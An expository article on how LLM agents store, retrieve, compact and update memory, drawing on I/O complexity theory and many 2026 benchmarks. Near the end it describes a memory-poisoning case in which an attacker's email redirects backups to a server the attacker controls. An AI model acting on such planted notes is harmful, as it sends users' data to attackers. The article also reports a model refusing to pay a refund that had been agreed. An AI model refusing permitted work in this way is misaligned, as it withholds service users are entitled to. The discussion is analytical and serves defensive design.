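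A table of contents also takes up space. At 20 tokens per entry, a table of 10,000 tokens can list 500 notes. If the developer groups notes under headings, 500 headings with 500 notes each can cover 250,000 notes, but a heading like "testing" is a much weaker cue than a file name that mentions real invoices. Any table of fixed size can take only a limited number of forms, so once the store is large enough, some differences between stores won't show up in the table.

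The software could instead search at every step, using the latest request as the query, and put the top results in the window, so the agent doesn't need to decide to search. But the request "run all the tests" has little in common with a note about invoices at the end of the month, and an agent that has worked on the shop for a year may have hundreds of notes about tests. Returning more results makes it more likely that the warning is among them, but fills the window with irrelevant notes.

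The most reliable place for this warning is probably the billing test itself. The agent could add a check that stops the test from running on the last day of the month, which would work even if the agent never looked for the note. This approach works only when a warning concerns one identifiable action. A lesson such as "the two servers' clocks are an hour apart" could matter in almost any investigation, so there is no single file where the agent is sure to see it at the right time.

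## The cost of moving information between store and window

Even an agent that always writes the right address can load only a limited amount of text into its context window at a time. If a task needs more, the agent has to load some of the material, save what it has worked out, and make room for the rest. Computer scientists have studied this problem since the 1950s for computers whose data doesn't fit in main memory. In their terms, the window is a small, fast memory and the external store is a large, slow one. They measure a task by the number of transfers it requires between the two.

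### Sorting more records than memory can hold

The standard model comes from *The Input/Output Complexity of Sorting and Related Problems* (Aggarwal and Vitter, 1988). A file on disk has *N* records, internal memory holds up to *M* of them, and each transfer moves a block of *B* records. The model counts transfers and ignores computation in memory. This is a fair simplification for disks, because fetching data from disk takes about a million times as long as fetching it from memory (Vitter, 2008, *Algorithms and Data Structures for External Memory*).

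Reading the whole file takes *N*/*B* transfers. Up to a constant factor, sorting it takes

(*N*/*B*) × log base *M*/*B* of (*N*/*B*).

With 100 million records, room for 10,000 in memory and 100 to a block, the file has a million blocks and the memory holds 100 of them. The logarithm of a million to base 100 is 3, so sorting takes about 3 million transfers. The 3 corresponds to three passes over the file in a method called merge sort:

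1. The program loads 10,000 records at a time, sorts them in memory and writes them back, which leaves 10,000 sorted runs.
2. It merges about 100 runs at a time. It keeps one block from each run in memory, repeatedly takes the smallest record, and loads a run's next block when the current one is empty. This leaves about 100 longer runs.
3. It merges those into one.

Each pass reads and writes every block, so the actual number is closer to 6 million. A program that ignored blocks and fetched records as it needed them could take around 2 billion.

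Aggarwal and Vitter proved that no method can beat the formula by more than a constant factor. The records can be in *N*! different orders, and each transfer multiplies the number of orders the program could have produced by only a limited amount. The proof counts movements of records rather than comparisons, so even a program that already had a list of every record's final position would need about as many transfers, unless the memory was extremely small.

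If each record takes 100 tokens, 10,000 records fill a million-token window, so the example is about the right size for a current model. Three passes would bring 30 billion tokens into the window. At Claude Fable 5.2's price of $8 per million input tokens, that would cost $240,000, excluding output tokens.

### Calculations with intermediate results

Sorting only rearranges data. A calculation also produces intermediate results, and the computer has to keep each one in fast memory, send it to the store, or work it out again later. Hong and Kung (1981), in *I/O Complexity*, turned these choices into a game on a diagram of the calculation. Each point in the diagram is an input or the result of an operation, and arrows run from an operation's operands to its result. A red pebble on a point means that the value is in fast memory, and a blue pebble means that it is in slow memory. The player has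 four moves:

- load: put a red pebble on a point that has a blue one;
- store: put a blue pebble on a point that has a red one;
- compute: put a red pebble on a result if all its operands have red pebbles;
- delete: remove any pebble.

The player can use any number of blue pebbles but has only *S* red ones. The cost is the number of loads and stores.

To compute (*a* + *b*) × (*c* + *d*) with four red pebbles, the player loads the four inputs and stores the answer, which makes five transfers. With three, the player can't keep *a* + *b* in place while working out *c* + *d*, because that takes a pebble for *c*, one for *d* and one for the result. The player has to store *a* + *b* and load it again later, which raises the total to seven transfers.

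Hong and Kung proved that multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices by the ordinary method takes at least on the order of *n*³/√*S* transfers, where *S* is how many numbers the fast memory holds. For 1,000 × 1,000 matrices and a fast memory of 10,000 numbers, that is about 10 million transfers. Halving that count requires four times as much fast memory. For the fast Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into its frequencies, the bound is *n* log *n* / log *S*, so halving the transfers requires squaring *S*, from 10,000 numbers to 100 million. How much an agent would gain from a longer window therefore depends heavily on the task.

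These bounds assume the best possible sequence of moves. An agent rarely knows in advance what it will need, so the software must guess which text to drop. *Neural Paging* (2026) connects this choice to classical results on paging, the way an operating system decides what to keep in memory. With perfect foresight, the best rule is to drop the block whose next use is furthest away. A common substitute drops the block that has gone unused the longest. If the window holds 100 blocks, this rule can take up to 100 times as many loads as perfect foresight.

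### Scanning and indexes

Finding one item is simpler than sorting, and the amount of reading it takes depends greatly on how the store is organised. *The Library Theorem* (Mainen, 2026) treats the context window as a page that the model fills from the store, and counts how many pages the model must read to find an item.

Without any information about what is on each page, the model has to read them one by one. If the item is equally likely to be on any of *N* pages, this takes (*N* + 1)/2 reads on average, or about 500,000 for a million pages. A tree-shaped index avoids nearly all of these reads. Suppose each index page has 100 entries. The top page divides the million pages into 100 ranges of 10,000, a page on the next level divides one of those into 100 ranges of 100, and a page on the third level lists 100 individual pages. The model finds the item in four reads, three of index pages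 and one of the page itself.

Longer index pages would reduce the number of reads but could use more tokens. At 20 tokens per entry, reading three index pages of 100 entries each takes 6,000 tokens. With 1,000 entries per page, two reads are enough, but they take 40,000 tokens.

The difference grows if the agent adds to the store as it works. If it writes one page at each step and then looks for an earlier one, scanning takes on the order of *T*² reads over *T* steps, while an index takes on the order of *T* log *T*. For 1,000 steps, that is about 250,000 reads compared with at most 3,000. Mainen assumes that someone maintains the index with little work.

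The mathematics is the standard analysis of database indexes. Mainen also counts conversation history among the things an agent must scan. This is right for history that has left the window, but attention can search everything still in the window in one step.

#### Experiments with an index

Mainen tested the theory on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. Given a four-digit number, the model had to find the matching four-letter string in a store with ten pairs on each page. Without an index, it read a median of 3 pages when the store had 50 pairs and 21 when it had 500, close to the predicted 2.5 and 25. With an index, it read one page at either size. At 2,000 pairs, a search took about 914,000 tokens without the index and 6,000 with it. The gap in tokens is larger than the gap in reads because each new request resends all the pages read so far.

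To check that the model was using the index, Mainen shuffled the entries so they pointed to the wrong pages. With 500 pairs, the model's accuracy fell from 94% to 58%, well below its accuracy when scanning.

Another version put the pages in numerical order but gave the model no index. The model could still search by repeated halving, but GPT-4o-mini lost track of where it was and took 21 reads for 500 pairs, no better than with unsorted pages. The newer GPT-5.4 needed only 5, about as few as this method allows. With the index, it needs two calls, one to fetch the index and one to read the page. Mainen describes the index as five times better even for GPT-5.4, but that comparison leaves out the first call.

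The most surprising failure came with familiar content. Mainen replaced the random strings with one-sentence encyclopedia facts, filed under English words, and gave GPT-4o-mini a two-level index. With 200 facts, accuracy fell to 27%. The model used up its budget of 100,000 tokens in 22 of 30 trials, and in most trials it never opened a page of facts. With plain numbers and the same kind of index, the model was right every time. Mainen concludes that when the store held facts, the model generated plausible answers from its weights instead of following the index.

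The results suggest that both the content and the index contributed to the failure, although Mainen attributes it only to the content. With a one-level index and the same 200 facts, the model scored 100%. The extra level may have added another point at which the model could abandon the procedure. The paper reports this test only for GPT-4o-mini, so newer models may not have the problem. The proposed remedy is sensible either way: the model decides how to name and organise the pages, and ordinary software follows the index.

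### Counting everything an agent spends

In *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026) built a more general model of these costs. The context window holds *C* blocks of information and the store holds *S*. Their model assigns separate costs to calls to the language model, tokens in and out, blocks moved between window and store, and, if the store is a tape, each step of the tape's head. The software around the language model may copy and move blocks but can't create new ones. Every block must come from the input, a fixed list of constants, or a call whose cost is counted.

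Under these rules, Zhao and colleagues prove that running an agent is equivalent to the pebble game. Each call to the language model is a compute move, and each transfer is a load or a store. An agent can complete a calculation within a given number of calls and transfers exactly when a player can. The older bounds therefore apply to agents, including *n*³/√*C* for multiplying matrices. Filling an *n* × *n* table in which each entry depends on the one above it and the one to its left takes on the order of *n*²/*C* transfers when *C* is at most *n*. Zhao and colleagues don't extend the sorting bound to agents, because it comes from a different model.

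They also work out how many language model calls a store saves when an agent reuses old results. In their example, a chain of *n* steps produces results that a second chain needs in a scrambled order, which takes on the order of *n*²/(*C* + *S*) + *n* calls. With a million steps, a window of 1,000 blocks (*C* = 1,000) and no store (*S* = 0), that is about a billion calls, because the agent must keep recreating results it has lost. With room in the store for all the results, it is on the order of a million.

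#### How the type of access changes the cost

Two stores of the same size can differ greatly in how many steps it takes to retrieve information. Suppose a table has *n* entries, each containing the number of another entry, and an agent has to follow *k* of these links. If it can open any entry by number, it needs *k* reads. If the table is on a tape, the head has to travel to each entry in turn, and Zhao and colleagues prove that this takes at least 3*kn*/256 steps on average. For 1,000 links in a table of a million entries, that is 1,000 reads compared with nearly 12 million head movements. The tool in Zubić and colleagues' universality proof is this kind of tape.

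This bound applies only to an agent that doesn't read an entry until it finds a link to it. An agent with a large enough window could read the whole tape once and then follow the links from memory. With a smaller window, it could record shortcuts between some of the entries as it sweeps back and forth, which takes at most on the order of (*n*²/*C*) log *C* movements on average. Zhao and colleagues suspect that no agent with limited memory can do much better than following links directly or recording shortcuts, whichever takes fewer movements, but they haven't proved it.

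A stack is even more restrictive. A system with one stack can return *n* items in the order they arrived, without calling the language model, only if the window has room for just over half of them. If the store has numbered cells instead, the window needs room for only one item.

#### Resending the history

In a chain of *n* steps where each step depends only on the previous result, resending the full conversation at every step uses on the order of *n*² tokens in total, while sending only the previous result uses on the order of *n*.

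Zhao and colleagues compared resending the history with sending only the previous result, using GPT-6 Astra on 70 chains of 16 maths problems in which each problem used the answer to the one before. Resending the history took 35,124 input tokens per chain, and the model got the final answer right in 67 of the 70 chains. Sending only the previous result, with a check after each step, took 3,217 input tokens per chain, and the model got all 70 right. The check may explain the better accuracy, since the runs that resent the history didn't have one.

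Giving the model the whole chain in a single call used even fewer tokens, 1,311, and produced 65 correct final answers. The pebbling bounds don't cover this case because they apply only when each call performs one operation. They matter most when a task is too long or too error-prone for a single call.

Discounts for cached text also reduce the savings. On an artificial chain of 64 steps, resending the history took 7.1 times as many tokens as sending only the last result, but 1.72 times as many after adjusting for caching.

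### When one step needs more than the window holds

If a step's operands don't all fit in fast memory at once, extra transfers can't make the step possible. In the pebble game, an operation with *d* operands needs *d* + 1 red pebbles, so a player with fewer can't make the move. In the model by Zhao and colleagues, a call takes at most *C* − 1 blocks, because its output also needs space in the window.

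Many tasks that involve a lot of data don't need it all at once. To add up a million numbers, an agent only has to keep a running total. It still has to see every number, so if each call can read at most 1,000 of them, it needs at least 1,000 calls.

In principle, every computable task breaks down into small steps. Schuurmans's system reads one symbol at a time and can run any algorithm, including the arithmetic of a language model with a far longer window. Simulating such a model this way would take an impractical number of steps, so an agent needs a way to divide the task that keeps the number of steps manageable.

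Suppose a window has room for only two statements, and the store contains "Ana joined before Ben", "Ben joined before Carl" and "Carl joined before Ana". Any two of these are compatible, so comparing them in pairs doesn't reveal the contradiction. The agent can still find it by combining the first two into a note, "Ana joined before Carl", and comparing that with the third. But it has to pick the right two to combine, and a million statements form about 500 billion pairs. A standard algorithm quickly finds any contradiction among statements about who joined first, but nobody has one that does this for all kinds of statements.

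The remaining hard tasks are those the agent has no good way to divide. An editor judging whether a very long series of novels ends convincingly might rely on hundreds of small details from earlier volumes. An agent doing the same job could reread any passage it suspected was important, but some details matter only in combination with others, and a summary it wrote before reaching the ending would probably omit many of them.

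### Data that the model never reads

An agent with a code interpreter can avoid these limits when sorting, because a program can process all 100 million records without any of them entering the window. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds no longer hold if the surrounding software can compute new values itself. That software could, for example, multiply two matrices without calling the language model.

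*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) describes a system built on this idea. The software stores a long input as a variable in a Python session and gives the model only the input's length, a short sample and instructions for accessing it. The model writes code to search or split the input, and receives a shortened version of what the code prints. The code can also call a language model on pieces of the input, in a loop if necessary, and save the answers in other variables. Each round adds some text to the main model's window, which limits the number of rounds, but a single round can start thousands of calls.

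They tried the system on three tasks that need different amounts of the input:

- BrowseComp-Plus asks questions whose answers are spread over a few of 1,000 documents, which come to between 6 and 11 million tokens.
- OOLONG gives the model a long list of questions, about 131,000 tokens in all. The model has to decide what category each one belongs to and then combine the results, for instance by counting, so nearly every line matters.
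- OOLONG-Pairs uses a list of 32,000 tokens and asks for all the pairs that meet some condition on their categories.

The table gives scores out of 100 for GPT-5, which had a window of 272,000 tokens.

| | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole input in the window | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Code only | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| Code that can call a model | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
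| Code with up to three levels of calls | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

On BrowseComp-Plus, where the input was far too long for the window, code alone did nearly as well as code that could call a model. A program can search 1,000 documents for particular words, leaving the model only a few passages to read.

On OOLONG, code alone did worse than reading the list. A program can count categories, but it can't reliably decide which category a question belongs to, as the task requires. Letting the code call a model for each piece raised the score by 20 points. With another model, Qwen3-Coder, code alone did better than reading the list, 43.5 to 36.0, and adding model calls raised the score to 48.0. OOLONG had 50 tasks and OOLONG-Pairs only 20, so small differences between these scores mean little.

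Calls to a model can also hurt performance. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026) repeated part of this work with DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2. The system again helped on complex tasks but did worse than the model alone on simple retrieval, because it made unnecessary calls that wasted time and tokens.

### Judgements about pairs

In OOLONG-Pairs, the model has to judge each line only once, and a program can then check every pair. Other tasks need a separate judgement for every pair. *Implementing Semantic Join Operators Efficiently* (Trummer, 2025) gives the example of prosecutors looking for emails that contradict what a company's executives have said. One text might place a person in Houston in the afternoon, while another places the same person in Berlin at 1 pm that day. Recognising the contradiction requires knowing roughly how long the flight takes. A model could extract people, places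 and times from every text so that a program could compare them, but this would miss contradictions about anything else.

If the model has to compare every item in one collection with every item in another, the cost grows with the product of the collections' sizes. Trummer calculates the cost of matching 10,000 advertisements with 10,000 descriptions of what buyers want, where each text is 100 tokens long. The 100 million pairs add up to 20 billion tokens, or about $600,000 at GPT-4's price of 3 cents per 1,000 tokens.

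Putting several items from each side into one prompt makes this much cheaper. A prompt with 25 advertisements and 25 descriptions covers 625 pairs in about 5,000 tokens, which brings the total down to $24,000. Databases use the same method, called a block nested loops join, when two tables don't fit in memory.

The method needs one change for language models. A database can write out its results whenever its output space is full, but a model's answer shares the window with the input. If the answer runs out of room, the call ends and the software has to send all the input again. Trummer's program therefore starts with batches sized for few matches and shrinks them whenever an answer doesn't fit. Embedding search would avoid most of the calls, but it works best when matching items have nearly the same meaning, so it can do badly at finding contradictions.

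With a million-token window, 16 prompts of 2,500 advertisements and 2,500 descriptions would cover every pair, for $64 at Claude Fable 5.2's price. But each prompt would contain over 6 million pairs, and the model might not compare them all. GPT-5 scored 0.1 on OOLONG-Pairs with a list that filled only about an eighth of its window. Newer models may do better, but a developer who wants to be sure the model considers every pair may still have to pay for much smaller batches.

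## How today's agents keep notes, and what they lose

Most agents today save short notes in ordinary language, which the model writes while working on another task. Suppose an agent that manages a company's servers opens an email from the operations team on a Tuesday: "Until the Dublin server is ready, send the weekly backups to Frankfurt." The agent will need this instruction every Friday for months. The email entered the context window as the result of a tool call, and by Friday the window may have filled several times. How much of the instruction remains depends on what the software does each time the window fills and on what the agent has written down.

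### Paging between window and store

In October 2023, a team at the University of California, Berkeley, released MemGPT, which treats the context window like a computer's main memory and pages text in and out of it (Rijo 2026, *Agent memory*). *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du 2026) describes its three tiers: the window, a searchable database of past events, and an archive searched by embedding. The model moves text between them with tool calls such as `archival_memory_search` and `core_memory_append`, which adds a line to a block that stays in the window.

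In MemGPT, the model chooses what to move and how to phrase it, whereas an operating system pages automatically and moves exact copies. MemGPT's results therefore depend on how well the model follows instructions and how clearly the system prompt explains the tools.

Current products have kept the tiers. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a directory of notes for each project and loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of its index file at the start of every session, according to Rijo. Amazon's AgentCore Memory keeps raw conversation events for 30 days by default and extracts longer-lasting memories from them. If the extraction missed the line about Frankfurt, nobody could recover it from AgentCore Memory after those 30 days.

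### Saving a note before the text disappears

Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a simpler method: deleting old tool results. By default, clearing starts when the prompt exceeds 100,000 tokens. The software removes the oldest results first, keeps the three most recent, and replaces each deleted result with a placeholder. The tool calls stay, so the agent can still see that it opened an email and can open it again.

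If the developer has also turned on the memory tool, Claude gets a warning as the conversation approaches the threshold, so that it can save what it needs. The tool comes with a standing instruction to assume that the context window could be reset at any moment. Claude therefore has to judge what it will need later, usually in the middle of an unrelated task.

Anthropic introduced the two features together in September 2025. *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform* reports that they improved performance by 39% over a baseline on an internal set of complex search tasks, while clearing alone improved it by 29%. If both figures are relative to the same baseline, the memory tool added only about 8% on top of clearing (1.39 / 1.29 = 1.08). Most of the gain thus came from removing text, which fits the evidence that accuracy falls as the context window fills.

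Anthropic didn't report the number of tasks or the baseline score, so the 39% gain could be a rise from 20 points to 28 or from 60 to 83. It also didn't report a result for the memory tool without clearing. In a separate test with 100 turns of web search, clearing cut token use by 84% and let agents finish tasks that would otherwise have run out of space in the context window.

### Why a summary loses information for good

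Compaction replaces the conversation with a summary. In the version that runs in a developer's own software, Claude writes the summary once the conversation passes 100,000 tokens. The summary has to cover the task, the current state, important discoveries, next steps and anything else worth preserving, such as the user's preferences. In Anthropic's example, this reduces the conversation to 2,000 to 3,000 tokens. Anthropic now recommends a version that runs on its servers. According to its *Compaction overview*, developers can request a summary at any point or set a threshold that triggers one. OpenAI's server returns its compacted text in encrypted form, so a developer can't read it to check whether a particular detail is still there.

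By the earlier count of 16.6 bits per token, 100,000 tokens can hold 1.66 million bits and a summary of 2,500 tokens about 41,500. Many different conversations must therefore lead to the same summary. Suppose a conversation contains three facts:

- the web server backs up on Monday;
- the mail server backs up on Wednesday;
- the payroll server backs up on Friday.

The summary reads "Three servers back up once a week, on different days." A conversation with the web and payroll days swapped could produce the same summary. If the user later asks when payroll backs up, the model has the same text in both cases, so even a very capable one can only guess.

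Suppose the software also saved the three original lines in `servers.txt`, and the summary mentions that file. The summary is still vague, but the model can open the file and read the day. A good summariser would have kept the days if it had been given the question, but it has to write the summary before anyone asks.

The originals help only if the model has a command to retrieve them. When Anthropic's software clears tool results, the developer's application still holds the full conversation, but the model can't search it unless the developer provides a tool for that. Anthropic suggests that long-running agents use compaction to keep the context window small and memory files for anything that must not be lost in the summary. It also says compaction is poorly suited to tasks that need precise recall of early details or the exact state of many variables.

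Repeated summaries make the loss worse. Du imagines an instruction never to call the production database directly that survives the first summary but is gone by the third. *AMBER* (2026) measured something similar in web agents that rewrite their whole memory at every step. The memory first recorded why the website had rejected an action. By the second step only 25.6% of runs still had that record, and by the fifth only 0.8%. These agents repeated a rejected action 1.95 times on average, compared with 1.29 for agents that could only add to their memory.

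### Keeping the whole input as a variable

A recursive language model keeps its input in a Python variable and searches it with code instead of summarising it. Zhang and colleagues compared this with compaction and with OpenCode, a coding agent that had the input in a file. The table gives each method's scores out of 100 with GPT-5. CodeQA consists of multiple-choice questions about code repositories of up to 4.2 million tokens.

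| | BrowseComp-Plus | CodeQA | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compaction | 70.5 | 58.0 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| Input in a file (OpenCode) | 94.0 | 64.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
| Recursive model, one level of calls | 91.3 | 62.0 | 56.0 | 58.0 |

Only the first two columns are much use for judging what compaction loses, because the inputs for the other two tasks fit in GPT-5's context window. On BrowseComp-Plus, both methods that kept the originals beat compaction by more than 20 points. Part of that gap may be because the researchers, to save money, had the much smaller GPT-5-nano write the summaries.

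The ordinary file did slightly better than the recursive model on both tasks, so keeping the original text accessible seems to matter more here than recursion. But the recursive model did much better on OOLONG-Pairs.

The recursive model cost $0.99 per question on BrowseComp-Plus, compared with $0.57 for compaction. A few runs where the model struggled to find an answer raised its average costs. With Qwen3-Coder, which often wrote code with syntax errors, more levels of calls sometimes lowered the score.

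*Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (November 2026) uses much the same set-up, with a 20,000-character limit on printed output and a `SHOW_VARS` function that lists every variable. If the agent's emails were in a variable called `inbox`, the instruction about Frankfurt would stay there word for word. But the agent would still need a reason to search `inbox` on Friday, and the variable would disappear when the session ended unless the software saved it. Agents mostly rely on notes for information that has to last for months.

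### Wording the note

An accurate note would be "Weekly backups go to Frankfurt until Dublin is ready (operations email, 3 March)". A model might shorten this to "Weekly backups go to Frankfurt", which drops the condition, the source and the date.

*Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) audited the notes of two agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis, after running them through recorded conversations. Some of the proposals in these conversations applied only within limits, as the Frankfurt one does. When OpenJarvis stored such proposals, it kept the limits in only 4–11% of them. Of the stored proposals that the user had never accepted, the agents recorded 86–100% as confirmed. An agent that later reads such a note can't tell from it that anything is missing.

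### Filing and finding it

A memory system can lose a note by storing it in the wrong place. *Ground Truth First* (2026) tested a store with slots that each hold one current value. The system put a permanent allergy in the slot for the person's state of health. When the person caught a cold, the cold replaced the allergy. The replacement step worked as designed, but the system had chosen the wrong slot for the allergy.

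Khan and Lipizzi (2026), in *Memory in the Loop*, followed notes from saving to retrieval in a small experiment. A user planned a trip over six turns, stated five requirements in the first three, and at the end asked the model to list them. The software showed the model only the last four messages. Khan and Lipizzi tried several conditions, with five runs each:

- no memory;
- no memory tool, but an instruction to repeat every requirement at the end of every reply;
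- a memory tool with `remember` and `recall`, where `recall` returned the eight most similar notes;
- the same tool with a filter that silently skipped a note if it closely resembled one already in the store.

The table shows the average number of requirements, out of five, in the final answer.

| | No memory | Repeating | Memory tool | Tool with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 0.0 | 5.0 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
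| GPT-5-mini | 0.0 | 5.0 | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| GPT-5 | 0.0 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 |

The unfiltered tool never lost a note, but once earlier messages had left the window, the models couldn't see what they had already saved. They saved the same requirement up to four times in different words, and the duplicates displaced other requirements from the eight search results. In all 20 runs, the model listed exactly the requirements that the search had returned. The filter prevented most of these omissions. In one of the two filtered runs that still missed a requirement, the model had never tried to save it. When Khan and Lipizzi later repeated the experiment, GPT-5-nano sometimes saved the requirements and then never called `recall`.

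Repeating the requirements worked perfectly in this small task, even when Khan and Lipizzi extended the conversation to 25 turns. At that length, it cost 1.23 to 1.58 times as much as having no memory, while the filtered tool cost 1.00 to 1.26 times as much.

The paper also reports that tasks fail exactly when the facts they need span more turns than the window holds. That result comes from a simulation without a language model. The simulation introduced one fact per turn, varied how many turns the facts covered, and tried windows of one to six turns. It illustrates what a window is but doesn't measure how real models behave near the limit.

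In another of their experiments, the software decided when to search the store, instead of the model. GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini sorted 24 security alerts, half of them reworded duplicates. When the software checked the store before every investigation, neither model repeated any. When the store was too slow for any check to finish within Khan and Lipizzi's limit of 0.1 seconds per turn, the models investigated an average of 7.2 duplicates. They conclude that a store's speed can affect how well an agent does, which is true under that limit. But when the software loaded the store's contents once per turn, the models investigated only 0.4 to 0.6 duplicates, so a slow store needn't cause many repeats if the software reads it automatically.

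### Using a note that is in the window

Finding the right note doesn't guarantee that the agent will act on it. *When Does Memory Help?* (Mishra and Mishra, 2026) introduces MERIT, a benchmark in which agents have to use remembered facts in tool calls. For example, a user agrees to a refund amount in one session, the amount changes in a later one, and the agent has to pay the refund in a third. A program checks that the agent can get the amount in the third session only from memory, and then whether the agent made the right payment.

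With embedding search, GPT-4.1-mini had the current value in its window in 55 of these final sessions and acted on it in 30. The true figure is probably a little higher, because the automatic check sometimes missed a value that the agent had reformatted. In many failures, the window also contained the old value, with no date to show which was newer.

Claude Opus 4.8 failed for a different reason. Even with the full transcripts, it completed only 75% of the tasks, because it sometimes quoted the right amount and then declined to pay it. Its stated objection was that the only record of the change was its own earlier messages, which repeated what the user had told it. Mishra and Mishra count this as caution rather than forgetting, and such caution seems reasonable for refunds.

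### When the fact changes

In June the Dublin server is ready, and the agent saves "Weekly backups go to Dublin". If it leaves the old note in place, a search for where the backups go will return both notes.

In *TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026), a fixed program with no language model chose tools for a series of tasks. A hidden rule determined which tool worked, and the rule changed partway through. After the rule had fully reversed, the program succeeded in 21% of tasks with a memory that only added notes and in 31% with no memory. Before that, the add-only memory did well. Bronsdon (2026), in *Your AI Agent Remembers Everything. That's the Problem*, cites the two figures as a finding about agents in general, but they come from one phase of an experiment that used no language model.

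Keeping only the latest successful record for each kind of task also gave a 21% success rate. The old record kept directing the program to a tool that no longer worked, so the program rarely had a new success to replace it with. TEPA, the method Zhou and colleagues propose, counts failures as well and archives a note when recent results contradict it. It succeeded in 95% of tasks.

They also give a condition for when memory does harm. If a search returns the outdated note with probability ξ, and the agent then follows it with probability η, the agent's error rate is at least ξη higher than it would be with a store that has retired the note. If the notes that are still correct prevent errors in a share *b* of tasks, the agent is better off with no memory whenever ξη > *b*. For example, with ξ = 0.8 and η = 0.5, the correct notes would have to prevent errors in at least 40% of tasks to offset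 the harm.

With a real language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, answering 300 questions about facts that had changed, the add-only store scored 58.3%, and replacing each old fact with the new one scored 89.0%. Results on MERIT follow the same pattern. These are success rates on its customer-support tasks with changed facts, where agents without memory completed almost none:

| | Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4.1 |
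|---|---|---|---|
| Full transcripts | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Embedding search over old sessions | 75% | 90% | 70% |
| Summary rewritten after each session | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fact store that overwrites old values | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Each score rests on only about 20 tasks, and embedding search varied a great deal. Haiku 4.5 managed 30% with it on personal-assistant tasks.

The rewritten summary does well here because MERIT requires the latest value of a few facts, which a fresh summary naturally contains. It does badly in *AMBER* because the agent needs a record of past mistakes, which looks unimportant until the agent is about to repeat one.

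*MemDerive* (2026) is a benchmark of questions whose answers have to be worked out from data that keeps changing. Four memory systems scored between 30% and 48%, while plain keyword search over the raw records scored 58%. With the whole history in its context window, the model scored 80%, or 93% when it reasoned for longer. With only the relevant records, about 712 tokens on average, it scored 96%. Since the model could work out nearly every answer when it had the right records, most of the memory systems' errors came from what they had saved or retrieved. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) found that DeepSeek-V4-Flash relied on outdated memories in 16% of cases when it had the full conversation, 41% with a memory system called Mem0, and 49% with another called LightMem.

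Replacing old notes automatically can go wrong, because the software must recognise which note a new one replaces. In *TASK Memory* (2026), Qwen3-8B gave the current value of a revised fact 33% of the time when old notes stayed in the store, and 79% when the model judged which ones to retire. Retiring every note with a matching address, without that judgement, wrongly removed 47% of the notes in a store about a single subject. This method might remove "Monthly backups go to Frankfurt" along with the weekly instruction.

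Developers may also not notice when a memory library stops replacing old facts. *StaleBench* (2026) found that this step had disappeared from one library's default path between two releases, while the documented interface stayed the same.

Correcting the note may not remove the conclusions that the agent drew from it. Suppose the agent had also written "Start the Friday backup by 6 pm" because the connection to Frankfurt is slow. *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (2026) tested 462 questions after such corrections. Answers were right 90.7% of the time if the outdated conclusion stayed in memory and 99.6% if it was removed. Linking each note to its source helps an agent check the note, but *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026) reports that models allowed only a few checks often trust an outdated note without following its link.

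The safest design probably changes which notes the agent normally sees but deletes nothing. *What Should an Agent Forget?* (2026) marks an old note as replaced, links it to the new one, and keeps the original observations in a separate history. Anthropic's hosted memory stores keep earlier versions of each note. Keeping old versions matters more now that software also rewrites notes between sessions. According to Bronsdon, Anthropic and OpenAI both introduced this kind of background rewriting in 2026, calling it "dreaming". It can merge duplicates and retire old facts, but it can also drop a condition such as "until Dublin is ready", which would then remain only in an earlier version.

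### False and planted notes

A note that was wrong from the start does the same kind of damage, and no change in the outside world exposes it. *StateWise* (2026) ran 150 cases in which one record mattered to the outcome. Agents succeeded in 80.7% of cases when the record was correct, 38.7% when it was false and 45.3% when it was missing. Most of the loss came from lacking the correct information, so deleting the false record recovered little of it.

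Checking new notes against old ones can reinforce errors. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026) tested a rule that admits a note only if most stored notes agree with it. Once most of the stored notes were false, the rule admitted false notes and rejected corrections.

An attacker could email the agent, as the operations team does, and say that backups now go to a server the attacker controls. If the agent saves this as "Weekly backups go to" followed by the new address, the note omits the sender's name. When the agent reads its notes on Friday, nothing in them distinguishes this instruction from the others.

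## How errors accumulate over long runs

An agent can also put a false note in its own store by making a mistake. The universality proofs assume that every step is correct, so they don't show how long a model that sometimes makes mistakes can keep a computation going.

### The chance of a run without mistakes

Suppose a model gets each step wrong with probability *e*, independently of the other steps, and a single wrong step makes the run fail. The model then completes a run of *T* steps with probability (1 − *e*)^*T*, which is close to exp(−*eT*) when *e* is small. This probability falls to one half when *eT* reaches ln 2, or about 0.69, so the model has an even chance of completing a run of about 0.69/*e* steps.

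With one mistake per thousand steps (*e* = 0.001), a run has an even chance of completing 693 steps without a mistake. The chance of success is 37% for a run of 1,000 steps, 0.7% for 5,000 and about 1 in 10⁴³⁴ for a million. An even chance of completing a million steps requires an error rate of 0.0000007, or one mistake in 1.4 million steps. Running a 1,000-step algorithm on the small universal machine U(15,2) might take 10¹⁸ model calls, so the error rate per call would have to be below 10⁻¹⁸.

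Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, draw a more hopeful conclusion from the same formula. A model that improves from 99% to 99.9% accuracy per step gains less than one percentage point on a single-step test, but the longest run it has a 50% chance of completing grows from 69 steps to 693.

### Why a store keeps mistakes

A disk returns exactly what the agent wrote, including any mistakes. Suppose an agent keeps a warehouse's stock count in a file. The file says 412, a delivery of 30 arrives, and the agent writes 424 instead of 442. Even if it records the next thousand deliveries correctly, the count will stay 18 too low.

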